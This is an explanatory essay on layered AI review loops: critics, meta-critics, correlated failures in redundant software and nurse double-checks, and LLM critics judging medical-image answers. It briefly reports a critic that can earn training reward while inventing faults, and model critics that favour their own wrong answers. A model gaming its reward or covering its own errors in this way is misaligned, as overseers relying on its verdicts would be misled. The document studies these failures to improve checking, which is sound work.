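# Generator, critic and meta-critic review loops: when layered checking makes AI output more reliable

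## Generators, critics and meta-critics, and what stacked checks can remove

In a review loop, one process produces a piece of work and another checks it before anyone relies on it. In recent AI systems, both are usually large language models. The generator produces the work. The critic, also called a verifier, reviewer or judge, looks for errors and reports them or gives a verdict. Some systems add a meta-critic, which decides whether the errors the critic reported are real and whether they justify its verdict.

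People separated authors from checkers long before AI. Journals send manuscripts to referees who had no hand in writing them, and software firms have someone other than the programmer test the code. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) applies the same rule to proof-writing systems, on the grounds that models, like human authors, accept their own proofs. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early loop in which a single model wrote a draft, commented on it and rewrote it, for at most four rounds. On a task that asked for a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45. On mathematics it rose only from 92.9 to 93.1, because the models seldom recognised their own mistakes. For 94% of the answers, ChatGPT's comment was that everything looked good. Generator-critic loops also draw on generative adversarial networks,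 in which one neural network makes imitations and a second learns to tell them from genuine examples. An engineer at the AI company Anthropic cites these networks as the inspiration for a pair of agents, one generating and one evaluating.

### One report through the loop

Suppose a town council asks for a two-page report on its water supply and provides an engineering survey as the source. The generator's draft has two errors. It gives the reservoir's capacity as 4.2 million cubic metres instead of the survey's 2.4 million, and the population served as 31,000 instead of 13,000. The rest is right, including the statement that the old pumping station closed in 2019.

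The critic checks the draft against the survey and returns two objections. The first, that the capacity figure is wrong, is correct. The second, that the pumping station closed in 2018, is false because the council voted for closure that year but the station shut in 2019. The critic misses the population figure.

The meta-critic receives the draft, the survey and the two objections. It upholds the objection about capacity and rejects the one about the date. The generator corrects only the capacity and resubmits. The critic has no further objections, so the loop ends, and the council gets a report that gives more than twice the number of people its reservoir actually serves.

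Without the meta-critic, both objections would have gone to the generator, which might well have replaced a correct date with a wrong one. Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Critique*, call this over-correction, and found that critiquing every answer made performance worse. To prevent it, they use one agent that judges the answer but cannot change it, and a separate agent that makes the corrections.

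Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a loop that runs until the verifier accepts the output or it reaches a limit on attempts. If the generator cannot act on the feedback, drafts go back and forth without improving, and the system needs a fallback, such as handing the case to a person or returning the best attempt with a warning. A verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve nearly anything. In the guide's example, a system that answers customers' emails, the verifier instead compares each reply with the product documentation, the house style and the points the customer raised.

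### Three layouts

In the simplest layout, the critic only accepts or rejects an attempt, or scores several finished attempts and keeps the best. It sends no feedback to the generator, so it can help only by choosing well. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out at a computer's command line. A perfect selector choosing from every attempt on the public leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks, while the paper's own system, which uses a scoring critic, solved 86.5%. At least part of the gap probably consists of tasks that some model had solved but for which no critic picked out the successful attempt.

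In another layout, the critic's comments go back to the generator for revision. Saboo (2025), in *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK*, which covers Google's kit for building AI agents, separates testing a draft against fixed criteria until it passes, as with the syntax of a database query, from polishing a draft that already works. Rethlas, one of the proof-writing systems that Liu describes, uses a pass-or-fail loop. Its critic returns a summary, a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair, and the loop runs until both lists are empty. The generator keeps its working history between rounds, but each draft goes to a critic that starts with a blank conversation and sees only the draft and its references. Some generators can reject a critic's comments. In the training scheme of *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*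 (2026), a generator that receives an objection may keep its draft or revise it, and the verifier loses reward both for errors it misses and for objections it should not have raised.

In the remaining layout, a meta-critic reviews the critic's objections before they take effect. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced this step as meta-verification in *DeepSeekMath-V2* after noticing a weakness in how they trained their critic. They rewarded it for giving proofs the same scores as human experts, and a critic can earn that reward in full while inventing the faults it cites. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests the meta-critic's role in isolation. The draft and the grader's objection are the same in every trial, and the model only has to rule whether the grader was correct, which the paper calls "a judgment task, not a detection task".

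None of these layouts determines which component accepts the output. In *GANDR* (2026), a system that drafts legal answers, the critic audits every claim and writes instructions for rewriting, but a separate check of the answer's structure determines whether the answer is accepted. If the first draft passes that check, the system commits to it and only records the critic's verdicts.

### What a critic removes and what it costs

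A critic's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. One critic can do badly on both. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) ran ordinary model-based reviewers three times over ten invalid and eleven valid proofs. The reviewers kept approving some of the invalid proofs and kept finding imaginary gaps in some of the valid ones. Residual error, the share of wrong outputs among those the whole process accepts, matters most to the user.

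Take 1,000 reports from a generator that is right 70% of the time, so that 700 are correct and 300 wrong. A critic passes 95% of the correct reports and 20% of the wrong ones. It lets through 665 correct reports and 60 wrong ones, 725 in all, and residual error falls from 30% to 60/725, or 8.3%. The price is 35 correct reports, 5% of the good work. In general, if *p* is the share of outputs the generator gets right, *t* the share of correct outputs the critic passes and *f* the share of wrong outputs it passes, then

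residual error = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The generator's quality matters as much as the critic's. If the same critic checks a generator that is right only 10% of the time, about 65% of what the critic accepts is wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates the workload this creates for a human expert who must read everything the critic accepts. For each good item, the expert reads 1 + (1 − *p*)*f*/(*pt*) items on average, where *p* is the share of the generator's items that are good, and *t* and *f* are the shares of good and bad items that the critic accepts. That comes to 1.09 items with the stronger generator and 2.9 with the weaker one.

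Now let a second critic, with the same rates, read whatever the first one passed, and let a report through only if both approve.

| Arrangement | Correct reports accepted (of 700) | Wrong reports accepted (of 300) | Residual error | Correct work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 700 | 300 | 30% | 0% |
| One critic | 665 | 60 | 8.3% | 5% |
| Two critics with independent errors | 632 | 12 | 1.9% | 9.8% |
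| Two critics, where the second passes 80% of the wrong reports that got past the first | 632 | 48 | 7.1% | 9.8% |

The critic in the bottom row can be as accurate on its own as the one in the row above, passing 60 of the 300 wrong reports, but the first critic also passed 48 of those. Adding it loses 33 correct reports and catches 12 wrong ones, while adding the independent critic loses the same number of correct reports and catches 48 wrong ones. If the two critics' rejections of correct reports also overlapped, fewer correct reports would be lost, and if the critics agreed on every report, the second would change nothing.

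Overlap on this scale is realistic. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers in a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. If the judges were independent and each passed a fifth of the wrong answers, that would happen to about one wrong answer in 800. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of AI agents in economic theory, explains that a flaw passes if the model that proposes a proof and the model that attacks it both accept the same flawed lemma. Surviving an attack is some evidence for a claim, but it shows only that the verifier's attempts failed to break it.

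Sending rejected reports back to the generator lowers the error rate among accepted reports only modestly, if at all. If the generator starts afresh on the 275 rejected reports and is again right 70% of the time, the critic accepts another 199, of which 8.3% are again wrong. The 91.7% that are right is the precision ceiling, the highest accuracy that more attempts alone can reach with a given critic. Good comments can raise accuracy above this ceiling by making second drafts better than first ones. But even if every second draft were right, 6.1% of accepted reports would still be wrong, because the 60 wrong reports that the critic accepted on first reading are never sent back.

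Repeated review can also let errors through. Suppose the generator cannot repair an error and keeps resubmitting the report with cosmetic changes, and the critic has an independent 20% chance of accepting it each time. The chance that the wrong report is accepted within three rounds is 49%. A critic whose verdicts never varied would avoid this problem, but it would also never catch an error on a later reading that it had missed before.

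### Why a meta-critic is not a second critic

A second critic reads the work, but a meta-critic that reads only objections deals only with the reports the critic has rejected. In the example, these are 35 correct reports and 240 wrong ones. Suppose each report has one objection, and the meta-critic overturns 80% of the false objections and 10% of the true ones. It then restores 28 correct reports and 24 wrong ones. The process now accepts 693 correct reports, raising the share of good work that survives from 95% to 99%. It also accepts 84 wrong reports, so residual error rises from 8.3% to 10.8%. The meta-critic cannot catch the 60 wrong reports that the critic passed because, as with the population figure in the council's report, nobody objected to them.

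This meta-critic would lower residual error only if it overturned far fewer true objections. It restores 28 correct reports, so it can restore at most two of the 240 wrong ones before the error rate among accepted reports rises. It therefore breaks even when it overturns about 1% of true objections. Some designers restrict the role for this reason. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a first stage checks a rewritten proof component by component, and a second stage rules on each error the first stage flagged. The second stage may dismiss a flag only by quoting the passage of the original proof that supplies the supposedly missing reasoning. Its instructions also forbid it to raise errors in components the first stage left unflagged, so the design does not catch errors the first stage missed there.

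The better reason to have a meta-critic is that it makes a much stricter critic practical. Suppose a critic passes only 80% of correct reports and 5% of wrong ones. On its own, it would reject 140 correct reports. With the same meta-critic reviewing its objections, 672 correct reports and about 44 wrong ones pass, for a residual error of 6.1% and a loss of 4% of the correct reports. Both figures are better than the original critic's alone, although the meta-critic still overturns one in ten valid objections.

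OSVerify, the system that Nie and colleagues built for checking mathematical proofs, follows this plan. One agent searches a proof at several levels of detail for possible errors. Another examines each suspected error separately and classes it as not real, minor or substantial. The system rejects a proof if it finds one substantial error. On a research-level test set, with at most 5% of valid proofs wrongly rejected, the two agents rejected 58.0% of the invalid proofs. Taking sixteen ordinary judgments from the same model, and rejecting a proof when the share of votes against it passed a threshold, caught 35.9%. Nie and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the test set itself, which inflates the results for both methods. In a direct comparison of the two kinds of judgment, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90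 when it judged one named error at a time.

### Three questions for any review loop

The rates of 95% and 20% are based on the assumption that the critic recognises a good report more reliably than the generator writes one. Anthropic warns that evaluating a creative approach may be as hard as coming up with it, in which case the verifier may not reliably catch problems. Whether checking is easier than producing can also differ between layers on the same task, since Shao and colleagues report that reviewing issues a critic has already named is easier than identifying them from scratch.

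We cannot tell whether the layers fail on the same items by measuring each critic separately, as the two bottom rows of the table show. Finding out requires counting how many of the wrong outputs that got past one layer also get past the next.

A layer can catch more errors when it has evidence the others lack. The council's critic had the survey. With the draft alone, it could only have asked whether 4.2 million cubic metres sounded plausible for a town reservoir. *JuryProbe* (2026) compares these two situations by giving the same three small judge models a bare factual claim, then the claim with a trusted reference. An agent must also act on the evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in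 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Independent judges that read this unused evidence were among the controls they estimated would have reached most of the failures.

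## Independently written programs and double-checked medicines

Engineers of safety-critical software ran into the problem of overlapping errors in the 1970s and 1980s, when they tried to make programs reliable by having each one written several times. In N-version programming, separate programmers write N versions of a program from the same requirements, the system runs all of them on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Some systems used two versions and checked whether their outputs matched. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their results differed.

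The case for the method depended on the versions failing independently. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, two versions would then fail together on one in a million. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, suggested that versions that had skipped the usual verification and testing could be combined into highly reliable software at lower cost.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

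John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted that independently written programs fail independently, because people who solve the same hard problem tend to make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes their test. Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions (for instance, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same fault from every program.

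Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one version to fail, compared with about 127 expected from the individual failure rates if the versions had failed independently. Of those 1,255 inputs, 704 caused at least three versions to fail, when fewer than one would be expected in the whole experiment under independence. Two inputs each caused eight versions to fail.

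The statistical test used the same comparison. If the versions fail independently and version *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that none fails on an input is the product of all the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). Subtracting that and the chance that exactly one fails from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. The number of inputs in a million trials on which two or more fail then follows a binomial distribution. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

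The programs contained 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others, testing whether three points lie on a line, checked for an angle of 0 degrees or 180 degrees but not both. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Contact between students cannot explain the common faults, since all of them appeared at both universities. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others.

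### What the critics objected to

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had measured a casual classroom process. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and their own later experiment at UCLA found only one identical pair among 82 faults detected before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but never tested whether the versions failed on the same inputs. This mattered because many of the coincident failures in their own programs came from faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. A NASA-led group that included Kelly later ran that test on twenty programs developed by methods close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis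 that the versions failed independently.

The UCLA figures also suggest that testing does little to remove shared faults. Further tests after acceptance found five more faults in those programs, two of them identical. Knight and Leveson cite another study, of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that test designers tend to overlook the same cases as the programmers.

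Joseph's objection to the scoring is stronger. Knight and Leveson counted two versions as failing together even when their wrong answers differed, which a voter would notice. They replied that a system with no usable answer has still failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, but a railway can turn its signals red, and a reviewer can pass a disputed case to someone else. For uses like these, the count of 1,255 joint failures overstates how often a wrong answer would have gone unnoticed.

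Redundancy reduced failures in the experiment. The *Reply* reports an average failure rate of 700 per million inputs for a single program and 40 for three programs that vote. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that results varied a lot around these averages, and that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. They also describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70% of the main version's failures. This partly answers the objection that Knight and Leveson used students, but their program was also small, at most about a thousand lines, and they made no claim about other applications.

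### Why separate work fails together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already published an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Their model starts from all the versions that programmers might write for a given specification. Let *q* be the share of those versions that fail on a particular input, so that *q* measures how hard the input is. The probability that a random version fails on a random input is the mean of *q*.

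Now pick two versions whose authors had no contact. On any one input, each fails with probability *q* regardless of the other, so both fail with probability *q*². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of *q*² = (mean of *q*)² + variance of *q*.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of their mean failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance of the failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers worked in complete isolation.

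Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, and half of all versions fail on each of them, while no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.25% of inputs, but they fail together on 10% × ½ × ½ = 2.5%, ten times as many. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance of *q*. When one version fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 5% to 50%.

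A majority vote among three versions leaves the failure rate at 5%, because on the hard inputs the majority is as likely to be wrong as each version is. If 60% of versions failed on the hard inputs instead of half, a majority of three would get 64.8% of them wrong, and each additional pair of versions would raise that share. Even when versions rarely fail, voting can help much less than independence predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single version fails on only two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with this variation in difficulty it takes seventeen.

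The formula applies to checkers as well as programs. If a quarter of the 300 wrong reports in the earlier example would each fool 80% of all possible critics, and the rest would fool none, one critic passes 60 wrong reports on average and a second critic passes 48 of those 60, as in the bottom row of the table. How much the difficulty varies in practice has to be measured, and a figure for student programmers cannot be used for language models.

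Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same pool. In Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), the two teams may use different methods, such as different programming languages, and so find different inputs hard. The variance then gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = (mean of *q*ₐ) × (mean of *q*_b) + covariance of *q*ₐ and *q*_b.

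The covariance between two versions' failures can be negative, which means they fail together less often than independent versions would. Suppose a version written with method A fails on half of one tenth of the inputs, and a version written with method B fails on half of a different tenth. Each version fails on 5% of inputs, but they never fail together, whereas independent versions with the same failure rates would both fail on 0.25% of inputs.

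A negative correlation is possible in theory, but engineers cannot count on it. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. The correlation was negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment rather contrived. They also point out that a second method chosen for being different may be worse, and can fail so often that two versions built by the better method would have been safer. But if two methods are equally good on average, a pair of versions built by different methods should do at least as well as a pair built by the same method, even when the correlation is positive.

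### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the patient receives it. The policy at a children's hospital in Sydney told the two nurses to check separately and not to give each other any details beforehand. In 2016, observers there watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' charts.

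The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of those doses (1%) got an independent check. For 92.5%, one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug, and the remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These counts are high because they include departures from preparation instructions and hospital procedure. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

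Double-checking looked more useful where the policy left the choice to the nurse. Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of 1,577 such doses, and made 29 errors per 100 on those, compared with 37 per 100 on the rest. Only seven of these checks were independent. Perhaps a check helps more when someone asks for it because they are unsure. But these nurses also differed from the others in ways such as being less likely to be doing two things at once, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of those differences.

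Other studies of double-checking medicines are also inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed thirteen studies, ten of them observational, and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. It noted that most of the comparative studies did not define or measure independent checking. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one, though the researchers questioned whether so small a difference mattered clinically. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which promotes independent checks, responded to the review with an article titled *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using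 Them Judiciously*.

In a randomised trial published in 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared simulated medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked independently. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. Pairing helped nurses with at least five years' experience, who caught 63.2% alone and 82.5% in pairs. Among less experienced nurses, single nurses caught 73.0% and pairs 67.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Independent checking in pairs took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

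Double-checking helped, but much less than two independent checks would have. Nurses working alone missed a third of the errors. If both nurses in a pair had missed that many and their misses had been unrelated, pairs would have missed about 11%, but they missed 22%. Some planted errors were probably hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. But the trial also found a cause that their model leaves out, because it treats each person's failure rate as fixed. Nurses who knew that a colleague would check after them were less careful, and this was clearest among the less experienced. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Knight and Leveson's students couldn't rely on a later checker in this way, since each had to write a whole program and get it through its tests.

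Double-checking also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices an error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when the nurses began double-checking, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and did not notice the error. A stricter policy would stop nurses from prompting each other, but the students in Virginia and California made some of the same programming mistakes without prompting each other.

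## Medical image questions, and when checking is easier than answering

Two programs that solve the same problem tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Some checks avoid this because they do not repeat the work. For example, substituting 3 for x in x³ + x = 30 gives 27 + 3 = 30, which confirms that 3 is a solution. Someone who cannot solve cubic equations can still do this, and a mistake made in solving the equation is unlikely to recur in the check. People who build review loops often expect language models to have a similar advantage when they check answers.

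Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, formally state the advantage of checking over generating. In their example, based on the knapsack problem, a generator must pick, from *D* given weights, some that add up to exactly *c*. It writes its answer as a string of *D* zeros and ones, where 1 means "take this weight" and 0 means "leave it". Checking a string means adding up the chosen weights and comparing the total with *c*, which takes time polynomial in *D*. Generating a valid string is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

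A critic that can judge partial answers may save far more work. Suppose that the only acceptable string is *D* zeros, and the generator picks each digit, 0 or 1, at random. If the critic sees only complete strings, the generator needs 2ᴰ attempts on average, each *D* digits long. If the critic can tell after every digit whether the string can still be completed correctly, the generator needs only 2*D* digits on average. When *D* is 20, that is 40 digits instead of about 21 million. But such a critic may be hard to build. In the knapsack problem, deciding whether the first ten choices can still lead to the right total means solving another knapsack problem with the remaining weights.

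### Six models judging their own answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking has this advantage for questions about medical images. They gave six open-weight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, questions from five medical datasets, such as what kind of scan an image was, which organ it showed or where a finding lay. Each model answered and then, in a new conversation, judged whether its own answer was correct, using the image and the question but no reference answer.

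On average the critics accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong, about what a coin toss would give. In 27 of the 30 pairings of a model with a dataset, the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate. Judging from the scores for each model, the critics accepted about 81% of the correct answers, only ten points more than their rate for wrong ones. If a generator is right 41% of the time, as these models were in one of the experiments, 59% of its answers are wrong without a critic. By the formula for residual error, 55% of the answers the critic accepts are still wrong, and the critic rejects nearly a fifth of the correct ones.

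Jin and colleagues' explanation is that a critic can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it into the equation, but a proposed answer to a question about an image is only a hypothesis. To judge whether a mass is in the left lung, the critic has to find the mass, as the generator did. The researchers also tested five models on samples of general images, and these models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images. They treat this comparison as a reason to study medicine, and do not claim that the medical subject matter causes the difference.

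The critics were also more lenient towards their own mistakes. Each of the six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers that the six had given, without being told which model wrote each one. The analysis controlled for how readily each critic approved answers, how believable each generator's errors were and how hard each question was. All six critics were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a critic accepts half of other models' wrong answers, those odds ratios mean that it accepts about 70% to 90% of its own.

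This excess adds to the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. A model that checks its own answer is closer to one program run twice than to two versions written by different people.

Some of the excess may be a general preference for a model's own output, since the critics also favoured their own correct answers. In a sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Three of the six models account for most of that difference, and for the other three it could be due to chance. Whatever the cause, favouring their own wrong answers makes the critics less useful for catching errors.

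### Errors locked in by feedback

Jin and colleagues then sent each critic's verdict and explanation back to the generator, for up to five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up accepted while still wrong. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them.

Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over the five rounds, so the loop changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A likely reason is that the critics also rejected some correct answers, and the generator, which was instructed to provide a corrected answer, changed them. By the end of the loop, 87.7% of the initially wrong answers had received at least one favourable verdict.

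### Looking again at the same picture

One possible cause is that seeing a proposed answer sways the critic. Jin and colleagues therefore hid the answer and had the model solve the problem again from the image and question. When the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated it or was compatible with the same error in 79.0% of cases. In a separate scoring of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt was correct 8.3% of the time. A critic that accepted an answer whenever the second attempt agreed with it therefore did worse than an ordinary critic, accepting 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

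Another possible cause is that the critic makes too little use of the image. To test this, the study replaced each image with the most similar other image, usually from the same dataset and for the same type of question. The critics still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the correct answers they had accepted with the original image. Swapping the images therefore changed some verdicts, but it removed wrong acceptances only slightly more often than correct ones. The test is imperfect, because a similar image may show the same finding. In a smaller sample, neither marking the relevant region of the image nor cropping the image to it reliably helped the critics tell correct answers from wrong ones. Cropping lowered the acceptance of correct answers by 23.8 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 13.7.

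Evidence that bore directly on the answer did help. In another experiment, five models judged whether a marked box lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They gave a correct verdict 48% of the time without extra information, 44% when given the box's true position along the wrong axis (such as its height when the question was about left and right), and 57% when given its true position along the relevant axis. The position along the relevant axis was enough to settle the question, but the models often failed to use it.

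Approval from one of the models, Phi-4, could be weak evidence that an answer was correct. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers it had accepted and had it judge a different answer to the same question. It accepted the second answer too in 187 cases, including 63 of the 68 where one answer was yes and the other no.

### Contrast, Measure, Bind

Jin and colleagues propose a repair, MirageCheck, that reviews only answers the critic has already accepted, so it can only withdraw approvals. This differs from the meta-critic in the council example, which reviewed objections and could only restore reports. MirageCheck uses the same model at every stage, each time in a new conversation.

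Suppose the question is which lung contains a mass, and the critic has accepted the answer "left". In the Contrast stage, the model first answers the question again without access to that answer, and this time produces the answer "right". It then compares the two answers without the image and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as whether the mass is on the same side as the tip of the heart, which normally points left.

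In Measure, the model receives the image and the neutral question but neither answer, and records that the mass is on the opposite side from the tip of the heart. In Bind, it receives that record and the two answers, unlabeled and in random order, and chooses the one the record supports. Here it chooses "right" instead of the accepted answer, "left", so MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance.

The model uses the second answer to decide what to look for, not as a vote. On two of the datasets, counting it as a vote left accuracy at 63.0%. Choosing between the answers based on the recorded evidence raised accuracy to 64.3% and cut false acceptance from 63.2% to 48.3%. Removing any of the three stages made the results worse. Hiding the answers from the model during Measure had a smaller effect, with false acceptance rising by three points when the model could see them.

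Averaged over all six models, MirageCheck cut false acceptance from 71.0% to 44.8%. The best existing method, in which the model describes what it sees before it receives the proposed answer, cut it to 59.4%. MirageCheck also raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, from 55.2% to 59.8%. A critic that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. On the MedXpert-QA dataset, however, balanced accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary checking.

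On PMC-VQA, false acceptance fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, but false rejection, the share of correct answers rejected, rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. The averages for the six models imply that false rejection overall rose from about 19% to 36%. If the generator is right 41% of the time, half of the answers MirageCheck accepts would still be wrong.

Withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered balanced accuracy, so MirageCheck does more than make the critic stricter. It also needs many requests to the model, an average of 9.17 per answer on the two datasets where Jin and colleagues counted them. To test whether the extra requests alone explained the gain, they took a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts. On the same cases, the vote accepted 76.0% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 55.8%. But they ran the model at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its replies,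 so the nine verdicts were probably nearly identical.

With MirageCheck, average accuracy barely changed over the five-round loop, going from 41.2% to 41.3%. The share of initially wrong answers that received at least one favourable verdict fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, though for one model, MedGemma, it rose on three of the five datasets. The better critic prevented the loop from lowering accuracy, but it did not make the models better at reading the images.

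### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Language models do check answers better than they produce them when the task is to remember a fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this advantage arises in training. They invented 150 facts that no model could have seen before, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. After each pass through the data, they tested generation by asking what cures the disease, and verification by asking whether a named drug does.

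Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. At some points a model verified well above chance but could produce almost none of the answers. The gap usually closed with more training, though one of the smaller models kept it throughout. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models soon lost much of their ability to produce the invented ones, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Verification is probably easier because it needs only a yes or a no, while producing an answer needs the right words in the right order from the model's whole vocabulary.

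Recognition can also fail when facts change. Davidson and colleagues changed some of the facts and trained the models only on the new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked a question, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training data didn't include any statement that the old answer was now false, and real news often leaves that out too. So when a fact has changed, the same model may produce the current answer but, as a critic, also accept an outdated one.

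They looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using events from 2002 to 2024 with varying amounts of web coverage. For events with little coverage, such as winning lottery numbers, models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With somewhat more coverage they could only verify it, and with more still they could do both. The gap between producing and verifying an answer can therefore vary within a task, and the same model may show a wide gap on one fact and none on another.

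Davidson and colleagues also define how much a critic adds. If *α* is the share of proposed answers that are wrong, the critic's usefulness is

(1 − *α*) × share of correct answers accepted + *α* × share of wrong answers rejected − max(*α*, 1 − *α*).

The last term is the accuracy of a critic that always gives whichever verdict is right more often. For the medical critics, with 59% of proposed answers wrong, the formula gives about −0.08, meaning that rejecting every answer would have been right more often than they were. With MirageCheck the figure is almost exactly zero. The repair still has some value, because a critic that rejects everything gives no answers to a user who needs some, but these models remain far from having an advantage in checking.

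### Judging research proposals

A research proposal can't be checked against a known answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduced a benchmark built from 135 AI safety research proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance.

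To get clearer labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Because these pairs were chosen for being clear, people would presumably agree less often on proposals in general.

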